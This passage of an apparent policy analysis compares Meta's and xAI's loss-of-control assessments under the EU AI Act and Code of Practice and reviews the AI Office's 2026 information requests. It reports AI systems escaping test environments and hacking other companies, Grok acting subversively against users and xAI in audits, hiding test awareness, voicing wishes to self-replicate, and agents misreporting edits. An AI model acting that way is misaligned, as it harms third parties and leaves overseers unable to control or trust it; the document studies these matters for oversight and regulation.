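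In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a security test, after a contractor's error gave the model internet access (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, CNN). The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* relayed a report that the model was Muse Spark 1.1. Meta's July rating predates the disclosure, and the company promised a full retrospective once it had the facts. Its framework calls for promptly updating a model's report if a major incident materially changes the earlier risk assessment. The contractor denied that the model had broken out of its test environment. Even if it had, this would not have affected the rating, because escape from containment is among the emerging outcomes that Meta does not yet count toward it.

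### Meta's method against the six points

The six-point test drawn from the Code's requirements applies to Meta as follows:

1. Meta has assessed loss of control for its most capable models since April 2026, so it meets the first point, but its threshold is higher than the EU's. It covers models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the Act's figure, and smaller ones only if they are likely to rival the most capable models in a dangerous area.
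2. It partly meets the requirement for written scenarios. Its four scenarios start from particular abilities but end with the failure of a control, not with a particular harm. The scenario in which people gradually stop supervising AI is only on the emerging list.
3. It tests both what a model can do and what it tends to do, and it explains at length how evaluation awareness might have affected the results. This is the strongest part of its work, although the Contemplating report is much thinner.
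4. It partly meets the requirement for acceptance criteria. The framework contains numbers and states what follows from each rating, but Meta calls the numbers illustrative and makes a "holistic" judgement. In the first Muse Spark report, crossing a numerical mark does not automatically change the rating.
5. Apollo tested Muse Spark for loss of control in particular, which largely meets the fifth point for that model. But the framework promises outside experts only "where appropriate", so Meta has not committed itself to repeating the exercise. The loss-of-control section of the Contemplating report names no outside tester.
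6. The public receives far more than a summary, including unflattering results. What the AI Office receives is confidential. Meta promises "relevant authorities" only a summary, "as appropriate", of its assessments of internal use.

A company could sign the Safety and Security chapter and publish much less than Meta does. The main weakness of Meta's approach is that Meta itself decides which failures count, when to bring in outsiders and how much weight to give a bad score. A signatory also sets its own risk tiers, but it cannot skip outside evaluation simply because it considers such evaluation inappropriate.

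### Why Meta added loss of control

*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta's announcement of the new framework, attributes the change to more advanced models with greater autonomy and does not mention any law. This explanation is plausible, because a company has to prepare its tests before a model becomes dangerous. Muse Spark was not a very capable agent, but three months later Meta was selling a version that could use tools.

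Legal duties probably played a part as well. Article 55 requires Meta to assess possible systemic risks whether or not it signs the Code, and in April 2026 the Commission was four months from being able to enforce this. Parts of the framework also closely resemble the Code. Meta promises to review the framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has "reasonable grounds" to believe that the framework's adequacy or its own adherence "has been materially undermined". The Code's Safety and Security chapter has the same interval and trigger, in nearly the same words. Meta also promises its risk director enough human, financial and computational resources, which is similar to Commitment 8 of the Code. Meta probably consulted the Code when drafting these passages, which would make sense if it expected to have to compare its measures with the Code's.

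The main rival explanation is a Californian law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This includes the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user, if that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also explain how they manage the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight, a risk similar to Meta's two monitoring scenarios.

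Other details of the framework seem to reflect California law too. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", counting later fine-tuning, and Meta uses almost the same phrase. The framework also provides for giving the state government summaries of assessments of internal use and for letting employees report dangers anonymously, both of which the law requires of large developers.

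The influence of Meta's new leadership is harder to assess. Meta reorganised its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025 and put Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge as Chief AI Officer. This was shortly before Meta refused to sign the Code, so the new leaders did not oppose the refusal strongly enough to prevent it. Their influence may be clearer in the choice of tests. Cristina Menghini, who led the loss-of-control work on the Contemplating report, also co-wrote MASK.

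The text of the framework makes a purely voluntary change unlikely, but it does not show which of the two laws led to it, because both give Meta a reason to cover loss of control. Meta's treatment of a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would help to show this, because such a model normally falls under Article 55 but not under SB 53. If Meta assessed the model for loss of control even though it was not among the most capable, the EU duty would be the better explanation, and if Meta did not, that would point to California. If Congress overrode state AI laws, whether Meta then kept the commitments that match SB 53 would also be evidence.

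Dated drafts of the framework would show whether Meta began work on loss of control before California passed its law in September 2025. Any gap analysis that Meta sent to the AI Office would show whether it wrote the new section with that comparison in mind. Neither law requires Meta to publish results as detailed as those in the first Muse Spark report, so the people running the tests probably had some influence. If they left and the reports became much shorter while the framework stayed the same, that would be good evidence of their influence.

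## What xAI signed, what it left out, and how it assesses loss of control

xAI explained its choice in a two-sentence post on X on 31 July 2025. Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, quoted the post for Reuters. In the first sentence xAI declared its support for AI safety and promised to sign the Safety and Security chapter. In the second it complained that other parts of the AI Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were "clearly (an) over-reach".

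Like Meta, xAI did not say which measures it objected to. It criticized the Act as well as the Code, but leaving two chapters of the Code unsigned does not exempt a company from the Act. xAI did not reply when Reuters asked, outside business hours, whether it planned to sign the other two chapters. In September 2026 the European Commission still listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code and xAI as the only partial signatory.

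### The duties behind the unsigned chapters

The Commission's note about alternative adequate means applies to the four duties in Article 53, some of which are likely to be harder for xAI to meet than others.

The technical documentation should be the easiest, because any developer keeps most of the necessary records anyway.

xAI must also inform the companies that build on Grok. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published under the company's current trading name, lists the channels through which they can reach the model. These include xAI's own interface for developers, the coding tool Cursor, and services such as Databricks, Snowflake and Cloudflare. The card already contains some of what such companies need, including many test results and a warning against letting Grok make high-stakes decisions in medicine, law or finance without human oversight.

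The copyright policy is harder to assess. xAI describes Grok 4.6's initial training data as publicly available data, data it generated itself, and other data to which it has the necessary rights. It does not say in the card whether it removed public material whose owners had opted out of text and data mining. Such opt-outs are the one thing the Act specifically requires a copyright policy to address, and xAI could cover them in a separate policy.

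The fourth duty, to publish a summary of training content, is the same for signatories and non-signatories, so leaving the chapters unsigned did not reduce this obligation for xAI.

### Why sign the most demanding chapter?

xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter, which calls for risk tiers, outside evaluators and detailed reports to the AI Office. It did not sign the Transparency chapter, which mainly offers a form for recording facts, so it did roughly the opposite of what a company would do if it wanted to promise as little as possible.

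xAI's own explanation is that it supports safety regulation and objects to the rest. This fits the public views of its founder, Elon Musk, who has called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. It fits the company's conduct at the time less well. Two weeks before the announcement, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that the company had launched its newest model without a system card, the safety report that leading developers normally publish. The version of xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) that is now public has the date 20 August.

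The chapter may also have added less work for xAI than its length suggests. Article 55 already required the company to assess and reduce systemic risks, and xAI published a safety framework three weeks after the announcement, so it was probably already working on one. Signing let it present that work in a form the AI Office had accepted. It still added some work, since outside evaluation goes beyond what the Act requires, though companies can also work on safety without following the chapter.

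xAI's own objection is the best available explanation for its decision not to sign the Copyright chapter, since copyright is the only subject it singled out. xAI trains its models partly on public internet data, and the chapter would have committed it to particular practices for collecting such data and preventing infringing output. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train on similar material and signed anyway, so exposure to copyright claims cannot be the whole reason. xAI seems to have given more weight than they did to keeping its freedom where the law is unsettled.

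xAI criticised the remaining chapter, Transparency, only as one of the Code's unnamed "other parts". A dispute in California gives a better idea of what xAI may have disliked about it.

### The California lawsuit

At the end of December 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The company argued that the law would force it to give up trade secrets and would violate its freedom of speech.

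xAI (2025) nevertheless published a training-data disclosure as an appendix to a safety framework dated 30 December. According to the disclosure, Grok's training data came from the public internet, third parties, users or contractors, and xAI itself. The company put its datasets at "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens" (words or parts of words) and gave the approximate month when it began training each model. It said it had bought or licensed some datasets, but did not name any dataset, website or supplier.

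The lawsuit therefore shows that xAI objects to disclosure, which overlaps only partly with the complaint of July 2025. The nearest equivalent in EU law is the public summary, which xAI must provide regardless of the Code. A disclosure as general as the Californian one would probably not count as "sufficiently detailed" in Europe. The case also helps explain why xAI did not sign the Transparency chapter, even though documentation under that chapter goes to the AI Office and to companies that use the model, with protection for trade secrets. The case is weak evidence about xAI's position on copyright, because a developer can keep its data secret and still respect every opt-out.

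### Which company the signature binds

Since signing, xAI has merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and now operates as SpaceXAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Grok 4.5, launched on 8 July 2026, as the company's first model since it went public and acquired Cursor.

The legal entity behind the AI models still exists after these changes. A footnote in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) explains that XAI LLC does business as SpaceXAI, and the Grok 4.6 card repeats this. XAI LLC also issued the company's latest safety framework, so it is most likely the entity that must now follow the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission's list gives only the name "xAI", without a legal form, so it does not settle which company in the group signed in 2025. The commitment would not end just because the company has a new owner. It would end if the company withdrew, but the Commission still listed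 xAI more than a year after the announcement.

The merger might matter more if the Commission fined xAI. The Act caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover but does not state whether that includes a parent company's turnover. If it does, SpaceX's revenue from rockets and satellites would raise the maximum fine considerably.

### The framework of August 2025

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025 does not mention the Code. In it, xAI (2025) divided the dangers of its models into malicious use and loss of control. It called exact loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", and decided to measure tendencies that could make many such scenarios worse. It chose two, deception and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.

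xAI tested for deception with MASK, a test of honesty under pressure that Meta later adopted too. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes it as a set of 1,000 questions. xAI would deploy a model if its dishonesty rate was below 50%.

AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* called it "crazy" to treat such a result as a sign of acceptable loss-of-control risk. The number is lenient, given that xAI allowed its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the questions about biological and chemical weapons that they should refuse. Meta's 2026 example limit is even more lenient if the two companies score the test in the same way, because a minimum honesty score of 40% lets a model lie in up to 60% of cases.

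A stricter threshold would not have solved the other problem, which is that a model's honesty does not establish whether people can control it. An honest model could openly refuse to shut down, and a model could exaggerate a product's merits on a customer's instructions yet still obey every stop command. Deception matters to control mainly because it can defeat oversight, but MASK does not test whether a model deceives the people supervising it.

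xAI also relied on Grok's presence on X, where the public can see its answers and complain about them. This is a reasonable way to find false or flattering replies. It would not reveal much about an agent changing software inside a company. The framework did acknowledge one serious difficulty, that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

About a week after publishing the limit, xAI released a coding model that exceeded it. The model, Grok Code Fast 1, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities and xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general-purpose assistant. The framework allowed xAI to release a model if its benefits outweighed the risks that a benchmark had identified. But it is odd to exempt a coding agent from a limit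 on loss-of-control risk, because it can edit files and run commands.

Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, came very close to the limit. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reported rates of 49% for the version that reasons before answering and 46% for the other, up from 43% for Grok 4. With 1,000 questions, a result of 49% has a margin of error of about three percentage points:

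1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031

The true rate could therefore have been above 50%. Sycophancy also rose, from 7% to 19% in the reasoning version. The model passed xAI's own test, but it was less honest than the previous model on the only measure that had a limit.

### The version written for California

xAI replaced the framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect. The new document, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, opens with a declaration that it complies with that law. It adopts the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, where the August version had focused on attacks that could kill more than 100 people.

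The treatment of loss of control hardly changed. The MASK limit, the sycophancy test and most of the wording are the same. xAI evidently worked from the August text, because a stray footnote and page number from it appear in the middle of a sentence about laboratory protocols.

The one relevant addition was xAI's promise to review catastrophic risks "like oversight evasion" before an extensive rollout for internal use. This addresses loss of control more directly than anything in the August framework, since a model with access to a developer's own systems has the best opportunity to interfere with its supervision. xAI did not say how it would conduct the review or what result would stop the rollout.

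### The framework of June 2026

The third framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, is the first to visibly reflect the Code's influence. It came eleven months after xAI announced its signature and about a month before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. xAI (2026) cites the Safety and Security chapter as the source of its terminology, uses the Code's four risks, and defines loss of control in the Code's words.

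| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Malicious use and loss of control | The same, including California's catastrophic risks | The Code's four |
| Limit for loss of control | Dishonesty below 50% on MASK | The same | No published number |
| Named tests for loss of control | MASK and a sycophancy test | The same | None |
| Third-party review | A section on what xAI may share with outsiders | The same | No such section |
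| Release despite a bad result | Possible if benefits outweigh risks | The same | Only if xAI judges the risk acceptable |

Much of the procedure also comes from the Code. xAI commits to gathering evidence that does not depend on the model, running state-of-the-art evaluations, modeling each risk, estimating its probability and severity, and monitoring the model after release. The evaluations could include model organisms and studies of how much a model helps people do harm, both of which the Code suggests. Before proceeding, xAI commits to comparing the risk with risk tiers and allowing a safety margin.

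Several of these changes are improvements. xAI now promises to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable, and it has removed the clause that let benefits outweigh a bad benchmark result. It plans to test AI agents in sandboxes, which is a better way to find dangerous behaviour than asking a chatbot questions. It also promises to protect its models against state-sponsored attackers and insiders. In August 2025 it had claimed only that its security could stop a motivated non-state attacker.

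The new framework is weaker mainly because outsiders can check less of it. Under the old one, anyone could compare Grok 4.1's score with the 50% limit and see that it had barely passed. The new one refers to risk tiers without publishing them, and to "a set of benchmarks" for loss of control without naming any. xAI also removed the section on transparency, under which it might have published benchmark results and the share of its code that AI writes.

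A fuller version may exist, since the Code requires companies to give the whole framework only to the AI Office. The Grok 4.6 card supports this reading, because it compares the model's biological and chemical knowledge with "FAIF safety thresholds" (FAIF stands for the framework's title), and the public text contains no such thresholds. Outsiders cannot tell whether any unpublished thresholds cover loss of control.

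All three versions include the sentence that calls exact scenarios speculative. In the June 2026 version, it appears a few pages after xAI claims to have written scenarios for the most significant risks, with causes, harms and safeguards. The two statements are compatible, because a company can write down a scenario and still think it speculative. xAI is also right that nobody can predict the details of a loss of control event. But its example, a superintelligent system that escapes and causes havoc, is the easiest kind of scenario to dismiss. xAI does not discuss the much more ordinary case of an engineer who stops checking an AI system's changes to training code.

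xAI also argues that many escape scenarios depend on hacking skills, which it already tracks under malicious use. That is a sensible economy in testing. It works less well for deciding what to do about the results, since the safeguards against malicious use are mainly ways of getting a model to refuse a user's request. In a loss-of-control scenario there may be no such request to refuse.

### Grok 4.20, the fullest assessment

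xAI's best published work on loss of control predates the June framework. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, has a separate section on the subject. The dishonesty rate on a modified version of MASK was 27%, well below the limit then in force. The model was also much less overconfident than Grok 4 when answering very hard questions.

The more relevant part is an automated audit in which an AI system expanded human-written outlines into detailed scenarios. Grok acted as an agent under pressure in these scenarios, and xAI counted how often it misbehaved.

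| Behaviour in the audit | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subversive action against the user | 23% | 22% | 14% |
| Subversive action against xAI | 12% | 12% | 4% |
| Spoken awareness of a test | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Here, subversive action means acting unprompted against the interests of the people in charge when those interests are highly unethical. In one example, Grok had wide-ranging powers and evidence that someone was deliberately flooding a village. Many people would want it to intervene, but the result is still a concern for loss of control, because humans cannot reliably direct a model that decides for itself when to disobey. The rates come from scenarios built to provoke such behaviour, so the fall between versions is more informative than the rates themselves.

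Making a model more obedient can also make it easier for the wrong people to misuse. When the audit used operator instructions that encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of cases, up from 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI attributes the increase to the model following such instructions more closely.

xAI asked the model, too, what it would choose to do without any duties or constraints. Grok expressed a wish to modify itself, increase its intelligence, propagate itself and explore the universe. Self-improvement and self-replication are both on the Code's list of sources of risk. But a language model can produce such an answer from the science fiction in its training data, and xAI reported no test of whether Grok would act on it when it had the means.

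The good results are less certain than they appear, for two reasons. xAI concedes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the 9% figure is a minimum. During training, a second AI model judged how bad Grok's behaviour was, and xAI lowered the reward accordingly. This may have made Grok better behaved, or it may have taught Grok to avoid only the bad behaviour that the judge could detect. The Code requires developers to report such limitations to the AI Office, but xAI does not discuss the problem in the public card.

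Outside evaluators tested an early version of Grok 4.20 for deception and scheming (secretly pursuing a goal its developers don't share). xAI did not name the evaluators or report their findings. It concluded overall that the model, with safeguards, did not pose significantly more risk than earlier ones. Those earlier models are a weak standard, since Grok 4.1 had come within a point of failing the honesty test.

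### The thinner cards of summer 2026

SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 eight days after the new framework took effect. Forkast criticised the company for launching without a model card, which came out on 14 July. Republic World's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.5 Ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Debut* put the expected EU release later that month, without giving a reason. The model card's delay may have mattered less in Europe, because the Code's deadline for a report to the AI Office depends on the European release, and a later release could have given xAI time to finish one.

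Neither the Grok 4.5 card nor the Grok 4.6 card, published on 12 August, has a section on loss of control. Both still have a short section on behaviour, but it includes only two relevant tests. Sycophancy was 0.01% for Grok 4.5 and 0.04% for Grok 4.6, and dishonesty was 0.67% and 1.90%, respectively.

These figures are far below April's 27%, but xAI had changed the scoring. The new version, MASK-Rectified, does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This is a fair correction, because obvious role-play deceives nobody. But xAI did not publish the new models' scores under the old method, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall comes from greater honesty. Between the two models that xAI scored the same way, the dishonesty rate nearly tripled, though from a very low level.

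xAI also described the honesty result for Grok 4.5 as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". Under the previous two frameworks it had been exactly that, a limit that a model had to meet before deployment, at least on paper. The audit for sabotage, the measurement of test awareness and the outside examination for scheming have no counterpart in the two cards.

Another test in the Grok 4.5 card bears on the same subject, although xAI listed it among the coding results. It checks whether an agent that reports making an edit or running a command actually did so. Grok 4.5's reports were fully true 84% of the time, compared with 59% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A supervisor should still not have trusted about one in six of Grok 4.5's reports. This test seems more relevant to oversight than testing whether a chatbot will lie about its beliefs under pressure.

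The cards also contain a good deal of evidence about AI research. On an internal set of tasks from the daily work of xAI's engineers, such as repairing training systems, auditing training data and writing new tests for models, Grok 4.6 scored 61.1%, up from 57.1% for Grok 4.5. Its closest rival scored 55.8%. xAI also asked an early version of Grok 4.6 to speed up the software that runs it. In five hours the model worked through 297 ideas and proposed seven changes, three of which xAI now uses in its public chat service. The gains were small, between 1.5% and 3.1%.

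Meta counts the ability to do AI research towards its loss-of-control rating. xAI presents the same ability as a selling point, under the heading "R&D enablement", and expects it to speed up progress elsewhere. xAI has collected some of the evidence needed for a loss-of-control assessment but has not published an assessment that uses it.

xAI may have done a loss-of-control assessment that its public model cards do not report. Under the Code, detailed findings belong in the confidential Model Report, whereas a model card is written for customers. xAI calls Grok 4.6 its most capable model to date, so if it counts as a new model under the Code, it probably does not qualify for the exemption for models that are no more capable than a reference model. In that case, xAI should have given the AI Office a full assessment of loss of control.

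### xAI against the six points

xAI has made some of its promises in its own framework and others by signing the Code. The table counts both.

| Point | What xAI has promised | What it has shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Always assesses loss of control | Yes, as one of four risks | A full section for Grok 4.20, two behavioural tests for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 |
| 2. Written scenarios | Yes, and it claims to have them | None published |
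| 3. Tests of capability and propensity | Both | Propensities and test awareness for Grok 4.20; capabilities measured, but not linked to this risk |
| 4. Acceptance criteria set in advance | Risk tiers and a safety margin | A MASK limit until June 2026, no public figure since |
| 5. Independent evaluators | Only through the Code | An examination of an early Grok 4.20, with no names or results |
| 6. Reports to the regulator and the public | Model Reports under the Code | Model cards; reports to the AI Office are confidential |

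xAI has made a stronger promise than Meta on outside evaluation. By signing the chapter, xAI accepted such evaluation as the norm, subject to the Code's exceptions, whereas Meta offers it only where Meta thinks fit. The signature matters because the risk-assessment sections of xAI's own framework do not mention independent evaluators. If the AI Office asked xAI about them, the Office could rely on the signature without having to argue about what the framework means.

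On published evidence, xAI assesses loss of control less well than Meta. Meta described four scenarios, named its tests and the scores that would concern it, and reported unflattering results from Apollo Research. An outsider can confirm that xAI made a reasonably serious assessment of one model in April 2026, but can confirm little since then. Outside organisations ran many of the tests in the Grok 4.6 card, from coding to refusals of nuclear questions, but xAI reports no outside test for loss of control. The evaluators who tested the model's hacking abilities received a version without the usual restrictions, which is the kind of access the fifth point calls for, so xAI could presumably arrange the same for loss of control.

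The second and fourth points depend almost entirely on documents that only xAI and the AI Office can see. If the unpublished scenarios include one in which people gradually stop supervising a model, and the tiers set a measurable limit for loss of control, xAI may meet both points in full. The published wording is not encouraging, since xAI has kept the sentence about speculative scenarios through three versions and removed the only number.

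## How the AI Office has used its powers since August 2026

Between 2 August and early December 2026, the AI Office visibly used only one of its new powers over general-purpose models, the power to request information. It questioned more than 30 companies in late August and sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. Both companies have signed the whole Code, so the closest scrutiny known so far has been of full signatories, not of Meta or xAI.

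### From a request to a fine

| Power | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | August and November |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model itself, with access to it | None |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Require a developer to comply or reduce a risk | None |
| Market restriction (Article 93) | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
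| Fine (Article 101) | Impose a penalty within the Act's limits | None |

According to Mondaq, the AI Office may evaluate a model if its developer provides insufficient information, then require changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. The Commission doesn't have to take every step in order, so it could fine a company for a misleading answer without testing the company's model.

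The power to evaluate models is probably the most useful of these for addressing loss-of-control risks, because a developer's documents may not reveal how its model behaves when it has a chance to evade supervision. In September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission was still building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this work. The lack of evaluations may therefore be partly due to the unfinished testing environments.

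### The two sets of requests in August

The first set of questions went to developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Office asked how developers prevent people, or an AI system, from stealing a model (theft by an AI system is directly relevant to loss of control). It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

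The second set of requests concerned copyright and the public summary of training content. Virkkunen told Euractiv that these requests went to developers that had not published the summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Mondaq described a narrower group, only those that had done neither.

Reports also disagree about what "more than 30 companies" covers. Euractiv and Mondaq applied it to the copyright requests alone. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) applied it to all the requests and quoted a spokesman who said the recipients were in the US, Europe and Asia. Mätzler wrote that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which suggests that many companies got a common set of questions and a few got a longer one. If so, that could explain the disagreement, and the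 total may be only slightly above 30.

The AI Office most likely sent the requests on Monday 24 August, the date Mätzler gives. His firm represents developers of general-purpose models in the EU, so he was well placed to know. The press reported the requests on 26 August, when Virkkunen said the Commission had used its powers "this week". Mondaq dates them 29 August, which can't be right because the press had already reported them. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* quoted.

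### What a "simple" request requires

The AI Office titled the August letters "Simple request for information". EU investigators often distinguish a simple request from one the Commission makes by formal decision. The two differ mainly in what happens to a company that does not reply.

According to Mondaq, a company may leave a simple request about an AI system (a finished product built on a model) unanswered, but it risks a fine if it replies with incorrect or misleading information. Mondaq describes requests about models as legally binding and lists ignoring one among the grounds for a fine. Euractiv also reported that companies must answer, but said the Commission sends a second request before it can fine a company for not replying.

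A developer that received the August letter therefore had to answer it accurately. One that stayed silent would probably have received a more formal demand before any fine, but it would have been unwise to count on that, because Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request and does not mention a second request. A false answer is riskier than a late one, because the Commission can act on a false answer without sending another letter.

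Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. These requirements give a company some protection against vague requests for all its information.

### Replies and further questions

By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). By then it had turned its attention to a series of incidents that summer. In July an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

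Virkkunen called a special meeting on 9 October of the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The European Commission lists the subjects as incidents of loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself. The panel's tasks include alerting the office to systemic risks, so its advice could lead to a model evaluation.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies under investigation. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), which describes the Euronews report, both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. These were probably the August requests, because they covered the same subjects and Virkkunen later described only two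 rounds of questions, in August and November.

A request for information can come before formal proceedings but does not open them, so the word "investigation" suggests a more advanced stage than the Commission had reached. Hardwareluxx noted in mid-October that the Commission had found no infringement and imposed no penalty.

The second round followed on 6 November. Virkkunen said in a briefing, covered by Diário de Notícias in *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, that all the companies had answered the August requests. The AI Office now wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to say how many incidents had occurred, which had taken place in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had since changed. Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

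Virkkunen acknowledged that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but said the Commission lacked a complete picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Incident reporting depends on companies noticing incidents, which is a weakness for signatories and holdouts alike. The Code's short deadlines begin only when a company learns that its model was involved, so they do little to reveal incidents the company has missed.

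Virkkunen said, when asked about the next step, that requests for information always come first but that investigations were also possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). By early December, there was no public sign that the Commission had opened an investigation into a developer of general-purpose models.

### Whether the Act covers escapes during testing

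The companies may have a legal defence. Some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover the summer's incidents, because it generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not apply to tests under real-world conditions.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who disagreed. The official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they start to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

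The Commission's reading has practical appeal, since a model that breaks into a company's computers does the same damage before its release as after it. But the reading is harder to reconcile with an exemption that depends on whether a model has reached the market. A developer could argue that an accident during testing does not count as offering the model to anyone. The exemption seems less applicable if the model was already on sale and the company was retesting it, so whether it applies may depend on the incident.

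The dispute matters more to Meta than to xAI. xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter, which covers risks during development and internal use. Meta has only the Act to follow, so it would have more reason to rely on the exemption if the AI Office asked about Meta's own test incident. But the Commission could fine even xAI only for breaking the Act.

### Have the holdouts been treated differently?

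The Commission had warned that developers outside the Code might receive more requests for information. Nothing made public so far shows this happening. The selection criteria for the copyright requests did not include whether a company had signed the Code, and the only two companies known to have received a second round of safety questions are both signatories.

In her speech on 9 October, Virkkunen named Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies whose agents had caused incidents, according to Punto Informatico. The Commission therefore knew that Meta, which had not signed the Code, had a similar problem, but it announced follow-up questions only for OpenAI and Anthropic. A likely reason is the scale of the incidents. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic disclosed three intrusions, while Meta disclosed one. The AI Office may also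 have been satisfied with an earlier answer from Meta, or have questioned Meta without announcing it.

The Code could still have indirectly affected who received the safety requests. Virkkunen told Euractiv in August that the requests did not go to every developer because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. Signatories have a regular forum for such dialogue in the Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. A company outside the Taskforce may have to answer questions by formal letter that a signatory could answer in a meeting, though OpenAI and Anthropic evidently received requests despite having signed.

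Virkkunen's description of the law may matter more to Meta than the number of letters. ECO reported that in November she said the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. The Act does not clearly require this, though the Code makes it the norm. Her remark to journalists does not settle the Commission's legal position, but it suggests that the AI Office may expect every developer to do what only signatories have promised. Mätzler similarly writes that the office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to comply with its "three chapters another way".

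### What the requests reveal about Meta and xAI

The Commission has not named the recipients. Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them, so their lack of response does not indicate which of them, if any, it had contacted.

Meta and xAI probably received the safety questions. In November Virkkunen said that the August request had gone to all the main AI companies, and it would be odd to leave out either one. But she had said in August that the requests did not go to everyone, so her later remark may have been a simplification. She also said that every company replied, which would include Meta and xAI if they received the questions.

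Less is known about the copyright requests. xAI is a plausible recipient, because it did not sign the Copyright chapter and has sued to block a California law on training-data summaries. Neither fact shows that it failed to publish the European summary or ignored the AI Office's informal questions. A large company could dislike the rules as much as xAI does and still have avoided the list by continuing to talk to the office.

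The only formal EU investigation known to concern either company's AI models is under the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act. The Commission opened it in January 2026 against the social network X, after manipulated sexual images made with Grok and possible child abuse material appeared there. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes the case, which is unrelated to whether xAI signed the Code.

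### Which models are within reach

A model that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The extra time applies to individual models, not companies, so Meta and xAI can each have a newer model with enforceable duties and an older one without them.

| Model | First release | Duties enforceable, if the model is on the EU market |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | From August 2027 |
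| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | From August 2027 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | November 2025 | Now |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 2026 | Now |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | July 2026 | Now |
| Grok 4.5 and 4.6 (xAI) | July and August 2026 | Now |

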